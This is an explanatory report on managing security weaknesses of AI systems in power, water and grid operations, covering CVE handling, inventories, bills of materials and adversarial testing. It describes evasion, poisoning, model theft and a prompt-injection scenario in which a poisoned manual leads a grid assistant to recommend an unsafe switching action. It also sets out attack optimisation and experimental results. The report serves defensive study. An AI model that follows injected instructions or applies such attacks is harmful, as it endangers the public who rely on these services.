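# Managing the vulnerabilities of AI systems in critical infrastructure: what is known and what research is needed

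## AI in essential services and how software flaws are normally managed

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose failure would seriously harm a society. The organisations that run these systems, called operators, have relied on statistical forecasts and automatic control for decades. Many now also use machine learning, in which a program derives a relationship from past data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. A grid operator might use one model to predict tomorrow's electricity demand and another to identify transformers that are likely to fail, while its engineers use a language-model assistant to search the maintenance manuals.

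Such models have weaknesses that ordinary programs lack. Someone who can alter a model's training data, or the measurements it receives in use, can change its output without touching any program code. Security teams have an established routine for handling flaws in code, but it was developed for products that have a known supplier and eventually receive a patch. Learned models often fit that pattern poorly.

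### Where AI sits in a plant or a grid

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve or the screen that shows control-room staff the pressure behind it. Office information technology (IT) handles email and billing. A failure in OT can flood a street or black out a town. OT also has to run continuously, often on old equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, notes that this leaves little time for testing.

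Engineers usually represent the arrangement with the Purdue Model, a stack of levels from the physical process up to the business offices. The AI uses below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

| Level | What is there | An AI use |
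|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and switches | Source of the readings that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or line | A lightweight model on the device that detects anomalies or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | Systems from which staff watch and steer one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
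| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including databases of past measurements | Prediction of when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and corporate systems | Language models and agents that help with business processes |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast, a classification or a control setting, mostly work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from the lower levels. The separation is loose in practice, because if an engineer follows a language model's advice in the office, it can lead to a switching order in the control room.

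Whether a model only advises or can also act matters at least as much as its level. The maintenance model at level 3 only advises. It ranks the pumps, and a person decides which one to open up. A model inside a level 1 controller can move equipment before anyone has looked at its output. A language-model agent, a large language model connected to tools, can also act, for instance by filing a work order. Even a model described as advisory is in effect acting if its forecast feeds straight into scheduling software.

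### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident

Security work distinguishes between weaknesses, vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of software flaws, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability. An incident is an event that harms or endangers the service, and staff often have to deal with one before they know whether an attack caused it.

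Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends on its surroundings. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, a demand-forecasting model used only for an annual planning meeting offers an attacker very little, but the same model becomes worth attacking when it is connected to the software that schedules power stations.

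Four kinds of attack on AI systems recur throughout the subject:

- Evasion changes a model's inputs during use so that its output is wrong in a way the attacker wants. Altered pressure readings might lead a leak detector in a water network to classify a leak as normal flow.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself, so that the model later behaves wrongly. False entries in a railway's maintenance records could teach a model that a dangerous vibration is harmless.
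- Model theft means copying a model, often by sending it many queries and recording the answers. An attacker might copy a supplier's online service for classifying power-line faults and then rehearse other attacks on the copy, unobserved.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads and then follows. Thapa and colleagues describe a grid operator whose assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An adversary compromises one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired member of the control-room staff accepts it.

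The difficulty of an attack depends on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack they know nothing of its internals but can usually submit inputs and see outputs. An attacker with black-box access can gain white-box access by stealing the model. Spring and colleagues cite work in which researchers, in special cases, rebuilt a model to machine precision from its outputs alone.

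Researchers also need a way to measure the size of an attack. They usually model an attack as a change *δ* added to the true inputs *x*, and allow any *δ* whose magnitude ‖*δ*‖ₚ stays below a limit *ε*. The subscript *p* specifies how magnitude is measured. With *p* = ∞, for example, the limit applies to the largest change in any single input. Setting a limit makes the mathematics tractable, but Spring and colleagues object that it often has little to do with real attackers, since a person with permission to change a file can generally change it as much as they like. The limit is meaningful only where evidence supports it or another safeguard enforces it, such as a check that rejects implausible readings.

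*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the record of an expert workshop, reports that attacks on AI systems had mostly occurred in research settings, though there was some evidence that real intruders had exploited deep-learning systems. That judgement dates from July 2022, before language-model products spread, so it is safer to read it as applying to predictive models.

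### An ordinary flaw, from discovery to repair

Vulnerability management is the continuing work of finding, ranking, reporting and dealing with weaknesses. Spring and colleagues divide it into six stages, following a framework from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. An invented but typical flaw shows how the stages fit together. A pump controller has a web page for changing its settings. The program behind the page copies the visitor's input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the input's length. Input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can exploit to run commands on the controller.

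*Discovery.* A security researcher feeds malformed text to the page until the controller crashes, then works out why.

*Report intake.* The researcher writes to the supplier, whose security team confirms the flaw and judges its severity. Most teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, current in 2020, has eight base metrics. Four measure how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to take some action. The other four measure the consequences: whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. A flaw that anyone on the network can exploit without a password, and that gives complete control of one device, scores 9.8.

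*Analysis.* The supplier's engineers trace the fault to particular lines of code and write a correction. They also classify it using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weakness types maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses on the list in October 2026. This flaw is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest types of software weakness.

*Coordination.* If other suppliers use the flawed code, somebody has to tell them, and everyone needs a common name for the flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers, and the authority closest to the product, often the supplier itself, has the right to decide first whether to assign one.

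The supplier and the researcher agree on a disclosure date. On that date, the supplier publishes a notice, the CVE record and, ideally, the patch, so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a patch is available.

*Response.* Operators look for affected controllers and either install the patch or limit the harm another way, such as by cutting the web page off from the wider network. Scanning software does much of the searching by comparing version numbers with the catalogue. In a real example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner that detects version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server can match it to the flaw CVE-2017-9788.

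When US federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, practitioners take "known" to mean flaws with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanners work in much the same way, so a flaw without an identifier is easily overlooked. Speakers at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that an identifier is only a name, and it does not show an operator which flaw to repair first.

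The catalogue is also under strain. It recorded about 1,500 flaws in 1999, its first year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that 50,000 to 70,000 are expected in 2026. AI tools that search for coding errors add to the workload, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the program had temporarily allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to assign identifiers to flaws their models discover. These are mostly ordinary software flaws rather than weaknesses in AI.

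### The same stages for a manipulated load forecast

Suppose a grid operator buys a load-forecasting model, which predicts how much electricity customers will use over the coming hours, and retrains it on its own records. The model takes in recent demand, the calendar and a weather feed. An attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals but can alter the weather feed changes the temperatures slightly. The model then forecasts evening demand that is too low but believable, so the operator schedules too little generation.

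Spring and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute examined problems of this kind in 2020. Two of the four worked in the institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles vulnerability reports. Their paper, an early statement of the problem, is a thought experiment about what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They first considered algorithms, using a CERT/CC notice that an attacker can force arbitrary errors from any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its error. They then considered individual trained models, using two person detectors that miss anyone wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern. Neither case involves a forecast, but the difficulties also apply to forecasting.

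Such flaws are easy to find, and one tracker had counted more than 1,900 papers on attacks and defences since 2014. They are harder to classify, because the forecasting program runs exactly as its developers intended. Musser and colleagues trace AI vulnerabilities to a complex interaction between training data and training algorithm, which engineers can rarely predict before training and cannot test exhaustively afterwards. Forecasts are also wrong every day, even without an attack. Spring and colleagues suggest that an agreed error tolerance could serve as the security policy, so that an attacker who pushes the error past it has violated that policy. This seems workable but awkward for analysts used to yes-or-no rules, because one evening's bad forecast is little evidence that a statistical limit has been exceeded.

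A CVE record must name at least one affected product and a type or cause, and both requirements are hard to meet at intake. This model exists in one control centre, and the CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available. The nearest weakness type, as reproduced in GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, covers mechanisms that classify inputs such as images or audio, whereas a load forecast is a number. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* listed only four such types in April 2026 and noted that it was still difficult to distinguish common attacks from the underlying weaknesses.

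Severity is also hard to score. Analysts using CVSS must assume a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be used in almost anything, including a car. Spring and colleagues gave the gradient-descent notice the maximum score of 10.0, even with the harm to confidentiality set to zero. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault. If nearly every model scores as critical, nobody can use the scores to choose between models.

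Analysis traced the pump controller's flaw to particular lines of code, but the forecast's flaw has no such line, and the root causes of flaws like it remain a research question. Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion in 2020 of how to build a system that shields a vulnerable learning algorithm from an adversary, and most published defence guidance had quickly proved inadequate.

Someone must then be told about the flaw, but it is unclear who. The supplier designed the model, the operator retrained it, and a third company runs the weather feed. Nobody owns gradient descent, which has been used to train neural networks since the late 1980s. Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as one of the things that would delay recovery in their grid scenario. Spring and colleagues see a hopeful precedent in medical devices, where regulators, manufacturers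 and security teams built working relationships over several years, though progress was uneven.

Security researchers who find a flaw normally warn the supplier and wait before publishing, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to publish without notifying anyone. The wait gives the supplier time to prepare a fix. If no fix is coming, it is much harder to say what the wait is for or when it should end.

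A scanner that reads version numbers will not detect a weakness in an AI model. Retraining the model may be expensive or infeasible, and Musser and colleagues warn that it can also make the model less accurate on non-adversarial inputs. They expect organisations to keep models with known vulnerabilities in service and rely on compensating controls, which limit the harm from a weakness without removing it. A new model can sometimes serve as the patch, as when Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving the machine-learning models. However, Apple released no details, and it controls both the model and the device, which few operators do.

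There is still no agreement on whether weaknesses like this should have identifiers at all. CERT/CC's own staff could not settle the question. Under the rules, a single identifier was the better fit for the gradient-descent notice, because nobody knew a secure way to use the method, but several analysts thought it should be classed as a type of weakness instead. They worried that organisations whose policies require a timely fix for every CVE would face one they could not fix. NVIDIA, a large supplier of AI hardware and models, argues that an identifier helps only if it marks a problem specific to one model, and that most attacks exploit properties all models share. It makes a possible exception for deliberately poisoned models. As a supplier, NVIDIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is a good one, because an identifier that applies to every model does not help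 an operator find the one to repair.

Vulnerability records so far suggest the same. CVELogic's *CWE-1039* lists only three CVE records under the adversarial-input weakness, one of them in Microsoft's Windows Hello sign-in system. In November 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, listed 29 under the prompt-injection weakness. The catalogue therefore includes flaws in products built around language models but hardly any cases of manipulated predictive models. These counts are rough because they depend on how each authority labels its records. The reasons reporting works so poorly for AI need separate discussion.

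An operator that uses a forecasting model in its control room and an AI assistant in its office cannot wait for that dispute to end. This report therefore covers how well operators can find, rank, report and contain such weaknesses with existing methods, what protective research is needed where those methods fail, and whether that research should be funded in parallel with AI development.

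## Listing the AI systems in use and who can influence them

An operator cannot test or repair a model that it does not know it has. Scanners that read version numbers can list much of an operator's ordinary software, but they rarely detect models. A load forecaster may be a file on an analyst's server, and scanners cannot distinguish a pump controller that contains a model from one that does not. Someone therefore has to find the models by reading contracts, interviewing control-room staff and tracing network connections.

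In joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to inventory all AI components and the components that rely on them. The components that rely on AI matter because a wrong forecast causes harm only when something uses it.

### What to record

Purchased models are the easiest to find, since there is a contract and a supplier to question. A model that the operator trained itself may have no paperwork, particularly if an analyst built it as an experiment and colleagues came to depend on it, but the operator still has the data and the people who worked on it. Models embedded in equipment are the hardest to find, because the purchase order lists only a relay or a controller. CISA and its partners report that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices, for example to predict grid frequency, and that some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

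For each model, the inventory needs at least five entries:

- **Version.** This includes the date of the last retraining, which can change a model's behaviour while the program's version number stays the same.
- **Data sources.** The operator needs to know what the model learned from, what it reads in use, and who can change either.
- **Hosting.** The model may run on the device, on the operator's own server or in a supplier's cloud, and each has different administrators.
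- **What acts on the output.** This may be a person, another program or both.
- **How to switch it off.** The entry should name who may do so, whether the supplier has to help, and what takes over.

The supplier may also switch the model off. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asks what happens to a plant if an AI application disappears overnight because its vendor has failed, and advises operators to document such dependencies. Lee runs Dragos, which sells OT security, but any buyer could fairly ask the same question.

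For a language-model agent, the list also needs to include the accounts it uses and what those accounts may do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the resulting report stresses detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, identities and third-party dependencies. CISA and its partners want each AI system to appear in logs under its own identity. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a strange work order cannot tell whether an agent or an engineer filed it.

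### What an AI bill of materials adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, including third-party code libraries. When someone reports a flaw in a library, the operator can search the SBOMs of its software to see which products contain that library.

An SBOM does not record enough about a learned model. Suppose two utilities buy the same forecasting product and each trains it on its own records. Their SBOMs would be identical even if only one of the models had learned from corrupted data. An AI bill of materials adds the parts that determine learned behaviour: the trained model and its version, any earlier model that developers adapted to make it, and the training data. If a widely used dataset turned out to be poisoned, an operator with such lists could find the affected models.

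There is little agreement on what the list must contain. CISA and its partners tell operators to request a software bill of materials (SBOM) and to ask about the models' supply chain, including where the models run. But they say an SBOM's minimum elements are the same for AI as for any other software, and they refer readers to a discussion paper by a G7 working group for possible additions. A vendor could therefore list its code libraries, leave out the training data, and still meet the minimum.

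An operator needs its own inventory even with a complete AI bill of materials, which describes only what went into the product. It leaves out, for example, a weather feed that the operator connected later and the scheduling software that reads the forecasts. The bill of materials can also identify a dataset but can't show that the data are clean.

### The joint guidance and its demands on vendors

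The guidance of 3 December 2025 comes from nine agencies in seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA and its partners arrange their advice under four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how AI fails in a plant and keep the skills to run equipment without it. The agencies consider that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.
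2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** An operator should first check whether an established technology would do the job, and then examine the data, the vendor and the difficulty of connecting the system to old equipment.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Somebody must be responsible for each system, and testing should begin away from live equipment.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** This covers the inventory, along with monitoring and fallback arrangements.

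The most useful recommendations for an inventory concern vendors. Operators should negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features. Operators should control when those features are on, and a data policy should state where operational data go and whether the vendor may train AI on them. Operators should also ask whether the product can work on site without a continuous connection to the vendor.

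One of the demands is that vendors go beyond the usual vulnerability notices and also tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would cover a weakness like the one behind the manipulated load forecast, which might never receive a CVE identifier.

The guidance is voluntary, so each operator has to negotiate these terms itself. A large grid company might succeed, but a small water utility buying a standard controller probably has to accept the vendor's contract.

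Standards offer limited help for now. CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards broadly address IT environments. CISA and its partners outline three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, none with OT in its title, and leave operators to judge how far the documents apply. A buyer therefore can't just cite a standard in the contract.

The guidance also includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets such as 25% less downtime and requires the operator to log changes to the data. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk of a missed failure, which an attacker would more likely want.

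### NIST's planned profile

NIST publishes a general framework for managing AI risk, and in April 2026 it announced a version for critical infrastructure, called a profile. According to the concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices and help them state their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on. It would take account of old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources. It would also emphasise resistance to deliberate attack at every stage of a system's life and promote visibility across the AI supply chain.

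The note mentions AI bills of materials once, as a feature of diagnostic assistants whose recommendations an auditor can trace. It doesn't define their contents.

No later draft appears to exist. NIST's *Concept Note*, the web page for the profile, dates from the same week in April and invites people to join a mailing list. NIST's AI programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, mentions other drafts but not this one. That page now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order, so searching NIST's newer documents for "AI" can miss relevant work. The parent framework is also under revision. Operators who want something from NIST sooner can look at its draft revision of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. According to NIST's September 2026 notice, that draft will include expanded guidelines on asset management, but the notice does not mention AI.

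### A load forecaster, input by input

The following inventory is for an invented utility. Its forecasting system predicts the next day's demand, and scheduling software uses the forecast to decide which power stations should run.

| Input | Who can write to it | What a false value would change |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | The weather company; administrators of the utility's connection to it | Too mild a temperature lowers the forecast, so too little generation is ready |
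| Recent demand | Field meters; staff and contractors with access to the measurements database | The forecast starts from the wrong level, and the next few hours are the most affected |
| Calendar of holidays and events | A planning clerk; anyone with access to the shared file | A working day marked as a holiday gives a morning forecast that is too low |
| Estimated output of rooftop solar panels | A second supplier, whose own model produces the estimate | Too high an estimate hides demand that the grid must meet |
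| Plans of large customers | The customers, through a web portal | A factory's restart is missing from the schedule |
| Historical records for retraining | Database administrators; the utility's analysts | The model learns a lasting error, perhaps only for certain conditions |
| The model file and its settings | The supplier, through updates; server administrators | Any forecast could change |

The middle column has to list accounts as well as job titles, because several people may use one login. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey of nearly 700 IT and security professionals. In the survey, 31% cited compromised credentials or identities shared between IT and OT, making this one of the two most common types of incident. SANS is a security training organisation, and the OT security vendor Claroty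 sponsored the survey.

An example shows why the last column matters. Suppose that on hot evenings each extra degree adds 50 megawatts of demand. A weather feed that reads two degrees too low then makes the demand forecast 100 megawatts too low. A utility with 300 megawatts in reserve can cover that error at some cost, but if a broken power station has already used up 250 of them, the remaining 50 are not enough. The inventory should therefore record how large an error the downstream system can tolerate and on which days that margin shrinks.

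Writing the table also reveals dependencies that nobody deliberately chose. The solar estimate comes from another company's model, and the utility may have no right to ask what inputs that model uses. Even if the utility can only record "unknown", the entry is useful because the tester then knows where to start.

### How inventories go wrong

*Undisclosed features.* A vendor may add AI to a product through a routine update. CISA and its partners warn that when vendors are not transparent, their products can contain hidden functions that connect to outside systems or alter normal engineering work. Operators often have little leverage to demand answers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 58% of the nearly 700 professionals in the survey said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. Only 20% had a fully functional programme for managing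 third-party risks.

*Unrecorded cloud connections.* A separate SANS survey on AI threats found that 26% of AI deployments in industrial operations can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through the cloud, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the AI could do this.

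That uncertainty arises because the AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are typically different companies, and none of them documents whether the combined system can send a command. The inventory could be wrong even if each company answers the operator's questionnaire truthfully, so the operator has to trace the whole path itself. The joint guidance recommends a simpler design, which also leaves less to trace, in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant.

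Suppose a utility's inventory of AI systems correctly records that control-room staff review each forecast from a model before the schedule based on it takes effect. Two years later, another team installs a large battery and programs its controller to read the forecast from the same database. The model and its inventory entry have not changed, but the forecast now controls equipment without review. An annual update would catch this late. It is better to require teams to request access before a new system reads the database, and to have the request itself update the inventory.

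Few organisations seem to have done this mapping. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey in which 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect equipment, safety or continuity of service. Nozomi, which sells OT security and contributed to the joint guidance, was one of the survey's sponsors.

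### How many operators use AI

The most relevant recent figure comes from the SANS survey on AI threats, in which 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security. If the 26% with write access applies to that whole group, AI can send data or commands to control systems at roughly one organisation in ten (0.37 × 0.26 ≈ 0.10), and about as many do not know whether their AI can.

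There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The article does not report how many respondents there were or how they were recruited, and it combines pilots with finished deployments. The announcement of the results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), acknowledges a sponsor and lists a marketing director from the security company OPSWAT as co-presenter.

Other surveys measured different things, so their figures do not contradict this one. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor that contributed to the joint guidance, surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that 19% use AI in four or more operational areas. This figure measures how widely AI has spread within organisations, not how many use it at all.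 Takepoint asked only about AI for OT security. Nozomi Networks reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning it, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions, so the larger figure mostly measures interest.

It is also uncertain how well operators know their ordinary equipment. In a survey by Honeywell, which sells control systems, 80% of respondents said their inventory of OT assets was complete or mostly complete, according to Trend's *Honeywell* (2026). In the Palo Alto Networks survey, most large operators could not see every asset on their OT networks. Much of the difference may arise because Honeywell's figure includes inventories that are only "mostly complete", which could easily omit an embedded model.

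All of these surveys rely on what respondents know and choose to report. The figures could be too low because security staff may not know about a forecasting tool that the planning department built, or too high because organisations already interested in AI may be more likely to respond.

No public source reports how many AI models operators use in any sector, how many of those came embedded in equipment, how many act without a person's approval, or how many outside parties can write to their inputs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. The survey results are consistent with that, but nobody can measure the gap without these counts. In its concept note, NIST is still asking operators to describe, among other things, current uses of AI in critical infrastructure.

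## Testing models that forecast and control the power grid

Once the inventory shows who can write to a model's inputs, a tester can measure how much harm those people could do. Ordinary software is usually tested with a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They succeed if they reach something off limits, such as an administrator's account. That standard would miss the manipulated load forecast, because someone who alters a weather feed may never enter the utility's network.

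### Planning a test

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, July 2026) proposes changing the standard for a successful test. A test would succeed if the tester found a feasible way, under stated assumptions about the attacker, to make an AI system violate an operational objective, which is an outcome the system is supposed to preserve. Breaking into a server would still count if it led to a violation, but testers could also succeed in other ways.

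The tester starts by setting an objective specific enough to test, such as finding out whether altered inputs ever leave the utility short of generation at the evening peak. Asking whether a forecast is "reliable" is too vague. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend defining objectives before high-impact tests begin, which stops the tester from picking whichever result looks worst afterwards.

The next step is to specify what the attacker can access, which the inventory lists. Staff at the weather company can change the temperatures but not the model file. A test that rewrites the model's internal parameters would therefore not represent them, but it would suit an attacker who had broken into the server where the utility stores the model.

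The permitted size of the change should match a safeguard that the utility has. For example, if the utility rejects temperature readings in its weather feed that differ from a second supplier's by more than half a degree, half a degree is a sensible limit for an attacker who controls one feed.

The tester then runs the system without an attack, to confirm that it works, and repeats the run with the attack. AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the report to state how many trials the tester ran, how many succeeded and which version of the model was running. They distinguish five outcomes:

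- *Confirmed penetration:* a feasible attack violates the objective consistently enough to support the finding.
- *Conditional penetration:* the attack violates the objective only in certain configurations or conditions.
- *Behavioural susceptibility:* the attack changes the system's behaviour, but not enough to violate the objective.
- *Non-security model failure:* the system goes wrong, but the tester finds no feasible way for an attacker to cause it.
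- *No observed penetration:* the scenarios produced no violation. Others still might.

This proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is an assistant that sorts security alerts, not a grid model. Under its definition, an AI system violates an objective if it "materially contributes" to the failure. When a person makes the final decision, a supplier and an operator could easily disagree about whether a misleading forecast did so. The five outcomes are still useful because they distinguish an attack that only changes a number from one that causes a shortage.

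Tests of grid models normally begin with a copy of the model, recorded data and a simulated network, so mistakes do no damage. The next step, hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects real controllers to a simulated grid that runs in real time. It can reveal what a pure simulation tends to leave out, such as communication delays or a protective relay that trips before a bad instruction takes effect. *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, from the US energy laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), describes a project to develop AI that detects and limits attacks on groups of small generators and batteries. The project's plans include a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, and NLR stages mock attacks on the AI models themselves in a facility called the ARIES Cyber Range.

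Models can next be tested on full-scale equipment. Idaho National Laboratory has its own test grid that can handle up to 138 kilovolts, according to *TAIGR*, the laboratory's description of a project on AI in the power grid. Few operators have anything similar, so most would have to go straight from laboratory tests to a limited trial in live operation.

In such a trial, the model first receives live data, but its output is only logged. The operator might then let it act in one district during a mild season, with staff ready to switch back to the old method. Testers should not attack a supply that customers depend on, but they can alter a copy of the live inputs and record what the model would have done.

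### Evasion as a search for the most harmful change

Mathematically, evasion is a search for the input change that does the most harm within a limit:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*\*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *y*\* is the correct output and *L* measures how bad the result is, while *x*, *δ* and *ε* have the same meanings as before. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026), *L* is the sum of the squared errors in a forecast of the next day's electricity prices. The correct prices don't exist yet at the time of the attack, so the attacker substitutes the model's own unaltered forecast plus a little random noise.

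That version of the attack is untargeted, since the attacker accepts any large error. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular false output and searches for the permitted change that brings the model's output closest to it.

A forecaster simple enough to solve by hand shows why the search matters. Suppose that a utility predicts its evening peak from 24 hourly temperatures, and each extra degree in any hour adds 15 megawatts (MW):

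forecast = *b* + 15(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₄)

The constant *b* covers everything other than temperature. The attacker may change each temperature by up to half a degree, and each change moves the forecast by at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 MW. The worst attack shifts all 24 temperatures in the same direction, which moves the forecast by 24 × 7.5 = 180 MW.

If there is no attacker and the temperatures instead contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a degree, some errors push the forecast up and others push it down, so they largely cancel. Because the variances of independent errors add, the typical total error is √24 × 7.5 ≈ 37 MW. The attack has almost five times the effect of these random errors, although the individual errors are of similar size. For *n* equally important inputs the ratio is √*n*, so adding inputs to a model gives a coordinated attacker a greater advantage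 over random noise.

With the full 300 MW reserve from the inventory example, the utility can absorb the attack, so the outcome is behavioural susceptibility. On an evening when only 50 MW of reserve remain, the same attack leaves the utility 130 MW short, which is conditional penetration. Normally distributed random errors would cause a shortage on about 9% of such evenings, so a tester who only added noise to the temperatures would miss most of the attack's effect.

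Real weather errors are correlated, because a temperature forecast that is too cool at three o'clock is probably still too cool at four. Ordinary errors of this size would therefore usually shift the model's forecast by between 37 and 180 MW. A badly calibrated temperature source could produce the full 180 MW shift without an attacker, and the utility would need the same reserve to cover it.

Most modern forecasting models are not linear, so the worst change is not obvious from the formula. Testers approximate it using the model's gradient, the rate at which *L* changes with each input. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can estimate it from the model's outputs, though this can take hundreds of queries, which the owner may notice. Either search can miss the worst change, as Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge about their own, so failing to find a harmful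 change does not prove that the model is safe.

### Four experiments on simulated systems

Researchers have run this kind of search against several models for power systems. Many use standard test networks from IEEE, the engineering association, so that others can compare results. The number in a network's name is how many buses it has. Buses are the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

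In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) studied the hours after a blackout, when a utility reconnects customers in stages and needs to predict how much power each group will draw. Kortmann and Cramer studied demand response, in which factories shift their consumption to hours when electricity is expected to be cheap. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked a controller that had learned by trial and error to keep voltages within limits. In the newest of the four experiments, *HKD-ACPA* (November 2026), Ren, Gao and colleagues created false measurements for a detector that identifies sabotaged transmission lines, without querying the detector.

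| Experiment | Network and model | Attacker's access | Permitted change | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Modified IEEE 123-bus network; neural-network load forecasters | Can alter weather data; knows the model or can query it | 4 to 8 weather entries were enough to cause failure; no stated limit on size | The study assumes an accurate forecast | Restoration fails in three of four sections; up to 81% of a section's load stays off |
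| Kortmann and Cramer | German day-ahead market; neural-network price forecaster | White-box; can alter market data | 0.1 standard deviations, the most the authors consider hard to notice | Savings of 3.2% to 8.3% on electricity costs | About 90% of the savings remain |
| Chung and Zhang | IEEE 123-bus network; learned voltage controller | White-box; can alter voltage readings | 10% of normal voltage | 650 voltage violations over 1,200 hourly steps | 5,437 violations |
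| Ren and colleagues | IEEE 30-bus and 118-bus networks; detector of sabotaged lines | No queries or model internals; has local measurements and past detector outputs; can block data and damage lines | 9 measurements, by up to 25% each | Detection score of 0.77 (30-bus) and 0.75 (118-bus) | Score of 0.52 and 0.63 |

The demand-response study is the most reassuring, but it also shows that the attack causing the largest forecasting errors does not always do the most harm. Kortmann and Cramer compared an untargeted attack with a targeted one that pushed the price forecast towards its mirror image, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The untargeted attack produced forecasting errors two to three times as large, but the targeted attack cost the factories much more.

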